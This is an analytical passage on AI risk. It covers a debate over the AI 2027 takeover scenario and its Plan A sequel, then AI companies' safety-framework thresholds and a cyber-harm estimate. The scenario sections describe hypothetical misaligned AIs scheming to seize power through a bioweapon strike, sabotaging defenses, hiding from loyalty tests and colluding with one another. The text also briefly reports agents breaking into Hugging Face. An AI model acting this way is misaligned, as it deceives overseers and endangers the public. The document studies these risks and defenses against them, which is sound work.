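Covering half the population's contacts provides much less than half the benefit. Most of the 18-fold reduction comes from covering the last buildings and people, which are usually the slowest and most expensive to reach.

The threefold reduction from quarantine also depends on noticing the infection, and the scenario's weapons cause no symptoms until the spray arrives. If tests miss the weapons, the remaining measures give a sixfold reduction. Buterin's answer is sequencing, which could reveal an unfamiliar virus before anyone falls ill. He thinks that with enough sequencing, it would be very hard for a weapon to spread worldwide undetected.

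An attacker with a robot workforce could also start outbreaks everywhere at once and keep starting them, which a natural epidemic cannot do. When the reproduction number *R* is below 1, each initial infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) infections in total, including itself. At an *R* of 0.8 that is five, so a release that directly infects a million people would infect about five million in total, which would be terrible but would leave nearly everyone alive.

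Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his figures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would be enough to deter an AI that is already powerful and has a lot to lose. The scenario supports him to some extent, since Consensus-1 waits unusually long to be sure of winning. Deterrence might only delay an attack, though, and an AI as influential as Consensus-1 could use the delay to undermine the defenses.

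Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words. He could imagine a long, confused war instead of a single strike, but he still expected humanity to lose it.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected to arguing about the weapon at all, because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. This is a good reason not to feel safe just because one method is blocked. But the objection applies to every defense against a superintelligence, so it doesn't help us judge how useful any particular defense is.

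### Hacked defenses and a stronger army

Buterin names three preconditions for collective defenses like these to work:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

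He thinks local control could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy their security systems from one big supplier or choose locally developed and open-source ones.

Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts, as he acknowledges. An AI that finds software flaws is very dangerous when only attackers have it, but once everyone has it, developers can find and fix the flaws in their own code before release. Buterin expects some flaws to survive because people have trouble specifying what they want a program to do, and others because companies will use their gains to write more software instead of safer software. He thinks neither reason applies to the few systems that keep people alive. His evidence that bug rates are falling is weak, because it is a chart he had an AI research tool compile. His better argument relies on the scenario's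 own premises. If a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

The argument shows that secure code would be possible. But in the race ending, Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity before the committee votes, and it is both the AI best at finding flaws and the one people would need to keep out.

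Kokotajlo also agreed that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden, total defeat, but argued that this would not be enough to win the war. Even if France's power grid withstood every hacking attempt, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones that the American and Chinese economies had spent two years building. This is a serious gap in Buterin's case, because filters and secure software would not stop an invading army.

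Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, considered whether local control could fill the gap. He doubted that police forces could match a national military but thought a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled every unit. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but predicted that it would not. He expected that it would slow the country down relative to China, that officials would already have decided OpenBrain's AI was trustworthy, and that OpenBrain's AI would be lobbying them.

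### Advisers that work for their users

Buterin proposes countering a superintelligent persuader by giving each person a slightly weaker AI, running on their own device, to point out tricks and falsehoods. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone as an early example. Since it would be hard to equip everyone in time, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

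Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent might have a system strong enough to check Agent-5's advice, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would be foolish to trust it anyway. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to test an AI's loyalty than whether they could build a loyal one. He expected a true superintelligence to be able to hide such a test from them, but thought an AI only somewhat smarter than people might struggle to do so for long.

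The story also relies less on extraordinary persuasion than Buterin suggests. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials trust Agent-5 because it gives them excellent advice and nothing bad has happened yet. An assistant that checks messages for manipulation would find little to report, because most of the advice would be true and useful.

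### Who builds the defenses, and whether anyone would notice sabotage

Demski objects to all of Buterin's countermeasures because, in the scenario, AI develops the defensive technology and the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defense threatened the takeover, the coalition could fail to invent it or supply a poor version.

This objection is much stronger for some defenses than for others. Air filters existed long before AI. They consist of a fan and a sheet of material, and anyone with a particle counter can check whether they work. Software that recognizes a new virus in genetic data is far harder to check, and a flaw in it could stay hidden until the attack. In Buterin's calculation, the fourfold reduction from cleaner air would therefore probably survive sabotage, but the threefold reduction from quarantine might not.

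Tom Davidson thought even subtle sabotage was risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts to draw up their own list separately. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could retrain it.

Kokotajlo responded by comparing Consensus-1 to OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and OpenAI is probably carrying out none of them. Few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because reasonable people disagree about what the company should do. Consensus-1 could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

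Finnveden pointed out that the analogy depends on who is applying the pressure. A few nonprofits can't make OpenAI change course, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company has comparable power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if all of OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5 and wanted the defenses. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about terrorists and China instead. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would make the effort. By the end they disagreed more about whether anyone in charge would look for sabotage than about whether people could detect it.

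Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defenses early, even without sabotage. He was addressing everyone who expects gradual progress to keep defensive AI ahead, and had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some had developed while using chatbots. He added that after Covid-19 governments did not even shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses. These examples count against inferring that a defense will exist because the technology for it does, though they do not show that defenses always come late.

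### Six months ahead of whom

Kokotajlo thought that even a friendly AI with a rich company behind it would probably lose if it were six months behind. The stronger AI could find an attack that the weaker one had not considered, or sabotage its preparations. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-5 think about 200 times as fast as people, so a six-month lead gives them a century of thought.

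Davidson replied that six months is short compared with the years it takes to install physical equipment or carry out a takeover. The scenario's dates support him, since Agent-5 appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A rival six months behind would reach Agent-5's level around May 2028 and have two years to install lamps and filters. According to another footnote in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 acts cautiously in late 2027 because humans still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. A six-month lead looks decisive only if the leader uses it to stop its rivals from acting at all.

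The lead over China is also smaller than six months, since DeepCent is only two or three months behind in late 2027. This close competitor protects nobody because its AI is misaligned and makes a deal with Agent-5. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months.

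*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) revises the earlier picture of the race. Two American rivals now trail OpenBrain by only one month going into 2027, because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The closer race removes one reason to assume that everyone else stands still, but the AIs could still cooperate with one another. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably join forces against humanity and divide the proceeds.

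Davidson asked why the AIs would not deal with people instead. A single AI that changed sides could expose all the others, and people can back their promises with courts and contracts, which AIs plotting a coup cannot. If each of five AIs had an independent 10% chance of informing on the rest, the chance that at least one would inform is about 41%. With twenty AIs, it is 88%. But the chances may not be independent. Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would be training their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might all make the same choice. Finnveden supported offering deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He argued that people might not offer enough, and that beyond some level of AI ability they could no longer tell which informer was telling the truth.

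### More time, and Plan A

Buterin writes that his arguments become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more room to develop and deploy defenses. They also agree that it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope it is aligned. In the slowdown ending, the president folds five trailing American companies into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A government that does this removes companies that might have checked the leader, which helps make the fixed-world assumption true.

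In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centers that each side can inspect, and together raise a shared limit on AI capability. Everyone in the world can use the AIs they permit. In the mid-2030s progress pauses at about the level of the greatest human experts, and AIs at that level work on alignment under close guard while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

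Plan A changes every condition on which the argument over the race ending turned:

| Condition | Race ending | Buterin's alternative | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Enough to absorb or crush rivals | Small, because capability spreads | A shared limit, apart from hidden chips |
| Aligned AI | None among the strongest | Some AIs are loyal to their users | A decade of research, with strict controls meanwhile |
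| Control of defenses | The misaligned AIs | Local authorities with open tools | Governments that inspect each other |
| Time | About two and a half years after Agent-5 | As long as possible | Ten extra years |

Institutions change more in Plan A than in AI 2027. Voters and politicians use AI forecasters to judge policies, and governments share the gains from very rapid growth. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a small part of the growth funds defensive technology. But Plan A treats progress as a source of danger too, because the technology that cures cancer could help somebody make a biological weapon. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that all of them monitor. Buterin had treated the medical cures in AI 2027 mainly as evidence of what defenders could do.

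Plan A partly assumes that institutions improve. It has the United States make only good decisions, though it aims to have every other country behave realistically. It is therefore not a forecast that institutions will adapt, and it does not withdraw the race ending as a picture of what happens if they don't.

Plan A also leaves part of Buterin's worry in place. Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Buterin had objected to the slowdown ending because survival would depend on a single superintelligent mind staying aligned, with no clear way back. Plan A may involve several such minds and much better evidence about them, but if that evidence were wrong, people would again need defenses that the AIs did not control.

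## Company thresholds and the year they compare against

Plan A would have governments set and enforce a limit on AI capability. For now, AI companies write most such limits for themselves. In documents called safety frameworks, they name abilities that would make a model dangerous and describe the safeguards they will have in place before releasing a model with those abilities. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, such frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

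A capability threshold needs a baseline, and several companies set theirs by naming a year. A threshold can hold fixed both the tools an attacker would otherwise have and the defenses the attacker would meet. Companies tend to specify a year for the tools but don't mention the defenses.

### Tools from 2021, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High in weapons or hacking needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical in any of the three needs safeguards during development.

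In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the comparison is with search engines, textbooks and online forums. OpenAI also refers to 2021 when deciding which risks to track. A risk has to be "net new", meaning that without advanced AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale and cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.

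OpenAI's thresholds for AI research use 2024 as the baseline. A model reaches the High threshold when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical threshold is for a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, to take a fifth as long as it did in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

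Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, uses 2023 as the comparison year for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses that threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of an expert they would otherwise have to recruit from a small pool, perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Those models could already answer many questions about biology, so a new model will usually show less uplift over them than over the tools of 2021. The threshold for known weapons covers significant help to people with basic technical training, and Anthropic names no comparison year for it.

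Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. This differs slightly from a comparison with 2021, because today's world without generative AI would still have today's laboratory robots and DNA synthesis machines.

OpenAI kept the 2021 comparison in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws. The document added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and containment inside the company. OpenAI did not mention the comparison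 years, and in September it was still applying the 2025 thresholds.

### The defenses an attacker would meet

A model that helps a novice crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology regardless of whether companies that sell DNA check their orders, how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak, or how long a vaccine would take.

There are good reasons to write thresholds this way. An ability is easier to test than a country's defenses, and a developer has a financial interest in believing that someone else will stop whatever its own safeguards miss. The drawback is that when outside defenses change, nobody can tell from the text whether the company should tighten or loosen the threshold.

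A few phrases do depend on present defenses. OpenAI explains its Critical threshold for biology by warning that a new pathogen could kill millions of people "with few available societal safeguards". That described the world in April 2025. In the same entry, OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness, and if that work succeeds, the description will be out of date. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers those that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, and that harm depended heavily on hospitals, lockdowns and the speed of vaccination.

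OpenAI's hacking thresholds, by contrast, refer to defenses without specifying a year. The High threshold includes automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and the Critical threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If banks and power companies use AI to repair their software, a model will need more skill to meet the same thresholds, as long as testers use up-to-date targets.

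This has already mattered for Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI tested Astra against current systems, that conclusion is evidence about the defenses of 2026 as well as about the model. A finding that a model beats the tools of 2021 would not be evidence about current defenses.

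Outside barriers also influence which risks OpenAI tracks. It sets no thresholds for nuclear weapons, partly because an attacker would still need fissile material and specialized equipment. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, partly because it thinks many of the solutions are societal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that much of the problem needs a societal response but did not think this excused OpenAI. The need for a response does not mean that one exists, and OpenAI mostly offered help with technical standards and state laws about the origin of AI-generated content. Those measures would do little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

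Microsoft comes closest to including defenses in general. It commits to assessing "societal and institutional factors" that affect whether and how a hazard occurs, according to an excerpt in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues' *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a GovAI review of company frameworks. This lets Microsoft account for a changing world, but it also leaves more to the judgment of a company that wants to release its product.

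### Old baselines and moving ones

A comparison with 2021, or with a world without generative AI, uses a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the AI that attackers can already use, so it changes whenever a company releases a better model. Anthropic's example of 2023 falls between the two, because it includes early AI models but stays fixed. *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, focuses on distinguishing such baselines. Williams and colleagues cite it for the idea of comparing new models with an earlier state of the world, such as the models available in 2023.

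The choice of baseline matters because small increases compound. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fraction *g* over the best tool already available, then after *n* releases the chance is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting value. The figures below are invented and assume a 1% chance with the tools of 2021 and a 15% relative increase with each release.

| Release | Chance of success | Rise over the previous release | Rise over 2021 |
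|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.15% | 15% | 15% |
| Fifth | 2.01% | 15% | 101% |
| Tenth | 4.05% | 15% | 305% |

If a company requires stronger safeguards once attackers' chance of success doubles, it will require them at the fifth release if it compares each release with 2021. It will never require them if it compares each release with the previous one, even though attackers are four times as likely to succeed by the tenth release as in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that companies might benefit from a common practice.

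But the moving baseline better matches a company's decision about whether to release a model. If attackers can already download the ninth model, withholding the tenth prevents only the last 15% increase. A comparison with 2021 would attribute the whole fourfold rise to the tenth model, including the part that withholding it cannot undo.

Old baselines also become artificial. Few people now work with only the tools of 2021, and search engines put AI-written answers above their results, so anyone running a trial needs rules to limit the control group to 2021 tools. Once every ordinary model beats those tools, the comparison no longer separates an unusually dangerous model from the rest, and a company has to rely on its next higher threshold.

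Specifying the attacker's tools by year also leaves open which year's defenses to assume. An attacker with 2021 tools could face the DNA suppliers of 2021 or those of today. If suppliers have tightened their checks since 2021, the two readings give different estimates of what the attacker could do without AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic texts do not make clear which reading the companies intend.

Anthropic had a related difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, which it revised in July 2026. One way to cross the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. If computing power and better methods together had been making training nine times as effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective each year. Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect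 without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help.

These baselines give different results if other sources of progress decline just as AI starts contributing. Overall progress might then stay at its historical rate, which would be twice the rate without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet its threshold, because a steady trend might continue. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but Anthropic could remain below it when AI was already responsible for half of the company's progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, would put the company close to the threshold.

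### Comparing with competitors

A competitor's latest model is the baseline that moves fastest. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon asks whether its model gives help beyond "existing tools", which might include other companies' models, while Microsoft names open-weight models. Google DeepMind might adjust its protection against theft if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

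OpenAI's policy is more detailed. The company may lower its own safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI therefore judges whether a model is dangerous against an old baseline but can set its safeguards against a moving one, so a model could stay above the High threshold while its required safeguards are reduced.

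Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into its threshold. A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither meets this condition, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker has worked in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold them all liable.

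Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies that justify the practice in their frameworks. They argue that once an equally capable model is available without safeguards, safeguards on their own model do little to protect the world. That can be correct, but only if attackers move to the less protected model.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, company A's safeguards stop 99% of those who ask its model, and company B's stop 50%. If everybody knows about B's model and can switch to it easily, they all use it, and 500 get help whatever A does. Now suppose half of them use A's model because it is better known, and the other half use B's. A's model helps 5 people and B's helps 250, for a total of 255. If A lowers its safeguards until they stop only 60%, its model helps 200 people and the total rises by 76% to 450, even though A's safeguards are still stronger than B's.

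Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is riskiest, or that switching is always easy. They doubt even more that two unprotected models are no more useful together than one, since an attacker can combine their different strengths. The argument is weaker still for other kinds of harm. Accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing the second nearly doubles the total risk.

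A company would also have to measure a rival's model and safeguards correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet established whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic would know much less about a competitor's model, and rivals may keep some safeguards secret for good reasons. Errors are likely to favor the company making the comparison, because it saves money if it concludes that a rival's model is both capable and poorly safeguarded.

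Even accurate comparisons could weaken safety standards. One careless developer could cause several others to lower their safeguards at once, or each company could accept a small increase in risk until the total became large, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. These increases compound like those in the table above, but they come from several companies, and none of them sees the whole rise. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

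### Anthropic's retreat from acting alone

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave up that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

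Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

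The earlier commitment was less absolute than Anthropic now suggests. Anthropic says it applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, but Williams and colleagues quote a clause in the 2025 version that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, and in 2026 it rewrote the policy around the same concern about other developers.

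Anthropic is right that the old commitment took little account of what competitors might do, but its new reasoning can also treat their behavior as fixed. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as considering the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable only if nothing Anthropic does affects them. A pause by a leading company might let its rivals slow down, or might persuade a government to act, and continuing might make its rivals hurry. If three companies each assume that the other two will never stop, all three continue, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

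The objections that Williams and colleagues had raised four months earlier apply here too. Williams and colleagues feared that comparing with competitors would let the least responsible developer set the industry's standard, while Anthropic fears that this developer will set the pace if careful companies drop out. Which danger is greater depends on how much a careful company achieves by staying at the frontier, compared with the risk that its own models add. Anthropic expects its safety research and policy influence to be worth a lot, but it also profits from staying at the frontier, so outsiders have reason to want that judgment checked.

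The new policy includes rules that make it easier to notice risk building up, though they don't limit how much can build up. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report estimating the risk that remains after its safeguards. It has promised to disclose when that risk is significant in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own share is small. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain what it knows about their models and how that affected its decision. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

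Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless or secretive rival, when a promise to delay would matter most.

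Two leading companies have nevertheless slowed down before any such promise bound them. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, Anthropic had added to its policy that it might pause even where no commitment required it.

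*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends heavily on what its builders and governments choose to do. The pauses are evidence that competitors' behavior can be influenced. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals moved ahead, because a company gives up less by halting general release than by halting development, which Anthropic also threatened to do in its first policy.

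### Harm figures in law

Lawmakers have defined the danger partly by the size of the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.

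OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to meet the company's legal obligations. The company's Preparedness Framework still defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under the first framework but could fall below the threshold for severe harm in the second.

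A harm figure is fixed, but whether a model can reach it depends on the world's defenses. If hospitals learn to restore their records faster, an attack that would have cost $2 billion might cost $500 million and fall below the legal threshold. A harm threshold therefore avoids one weakness of capability thresholds, though someone still has to estimate the harm in advance and decide which defenses to assume. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up gradually, so a model that contributed to a thousand separate attacks, each killing one person, would not reach the figure.

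California's law also contains a baseline for tools. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose AI model behind a chatbot). A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot, so this baseline is stricter than a comparison with competitors. But the baseline has no fixed date, so it changes as public sources do. As people publish more AI-written text, including chatbot answers on ordinary websites, it becomes harder to tell what would have been available without AI.

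Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Williams and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that the code appeared to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their own from theft, but that it was less clear whether they could do so for safeguards against misuse and accidents. The distinction makes some sense, since guarding a model's parameters achieves little if anything when anyone can download an equally capable model. Safeguards against misuse can still stop people who don't know about the open model or can't run it.

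To comply with the code and similar laws, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A company could use such a record to list the outside defenses it relies on, such as DNA suppliers that check their orders, and reopen its decision if one fails.

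## A cyber-risk calculation and the quantities it keeps constant

AI companies word their hacking thresholds so differently that an outsider can't easily tell which is strictest. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to make them comparable by converting AI hacking ability into expected harm in dollars per year. They offer the numbers as an illustration of the method and warn against using them to decide whether to release a model. They publish every input, so readers can see where the calculation holds the world fixed.

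### Ten kinds of attack

The calculation starts from the usual product of attempts, chance of success and harm per success. Anterola and colleagues apply it separately to ten attack pathways, which range from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each pathway, they estimate the harm that AI adds as

added harm = *q* × *N* × *P* × *H*

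Here *N* is the number of attempts per year without AI, *q* is the number of extra attempts AI makes possible as a fraction of *N*, *P* is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm per success. For phishing, they assume that there are 80 million attempts a year without AI, that 10% succeed, and that each success does $10,000 of harm, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that AI leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones succeed, which adds $19.2 billion.

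The table groups the ten pathways. It covers the case where anyone could use a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a public service.

| Attacks | Harm per year without AI | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Harm AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.25 billion |
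| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Attacks by the most skilled groups and by governments | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

A multiplier then adjusts the added harm for how the company releases the model. The multiplier depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability and speed they keep, how often monitoring misses them, and how much leaks out anyway. Publishing the model's parameters doubles the harm to $135.8 billion. A public service with safety filters reduces it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion. Vetting reduces exposure to low-skilled criminals a thousandfold but exposure to governments only about elevenfold, because a government can pose as a legitimate customer.

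Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's law. To get below that figure, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because California's figure applies to a single incident and their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes.

### Sources and guesses

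The $500 billion baseline comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*. They extrapolated to the whole world from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks the total into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defense. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims filed 859,532 complaints with the FBI in 2024, reporting $16.6 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, since many victims never report a crime and the FBI's data does not cover the whole world.

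Every dollar result scales with the baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, public access to the model adds $13.6 billion of harm, and with a baseline of $1 trillion it adds $135.8 billion. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm therefore holds despite the uncertainty in the baseline, though it depends on the other inputs.

Most of those other inputs are priors that Anterola and colleagues chose without direct measurement. These include the number of attempts on each pathway, most of the success rates, the extra attempts due to AI and all the release multipliers. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that the large share from phishing and fraud is a modeling choice rather than a finding.

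Some pathways can be checked independently. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled ransomware gangs that each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 6.4% of the time. At $165,000 per ransom, a gang of ten would take in about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. They compared the income per member with Russian programmers' salaries and judged it plausible. A similar check on each of the ten pathways could reveal an error in one even if the total was right.

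### What does not change

The central calculation keeps several things constant:

- Harm per successful attack. Ransomware costs a large company $4 million per successful attack, however much the company has improved its backups or come to depend on vulnerable software.
- Defenders' use of AI, which Anterola and colleagues set to zero.
- The success rate of attacks that would have happened anyway. Only the extra attempts benefit from AI.
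- Attackers' choice of pathway. Nobody gives up on a well-defended target and moves to an easier one.
- The effect of each kind of release, whatever other companies release. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, so restricting access may not keep exposure low for long.

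Leaving existing attackers unchanged makes the estimate much lower. If the 80 million phishing attempts that happen anyway also succeeded 12% of the time, they would cause another $16 billion of harm. Making the same change on every pathway where AI raises the success rate adds $96.5 billion, more than the original estimate. Anterola and colleagues' general formula allows for existing attackers to become more successful, but their central calculation leaves this out.

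Ignoring defensive AI, by contrast, raises the estimate. Anterola and colleagues attribute about 73% of the added harm to phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, where they think defensive AI is most mature. They calculate that preventing half of this portion would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion. They conclude that the harm from public access would still exceed $1 billion unless defensive AI also stopped intrusions into large companies.

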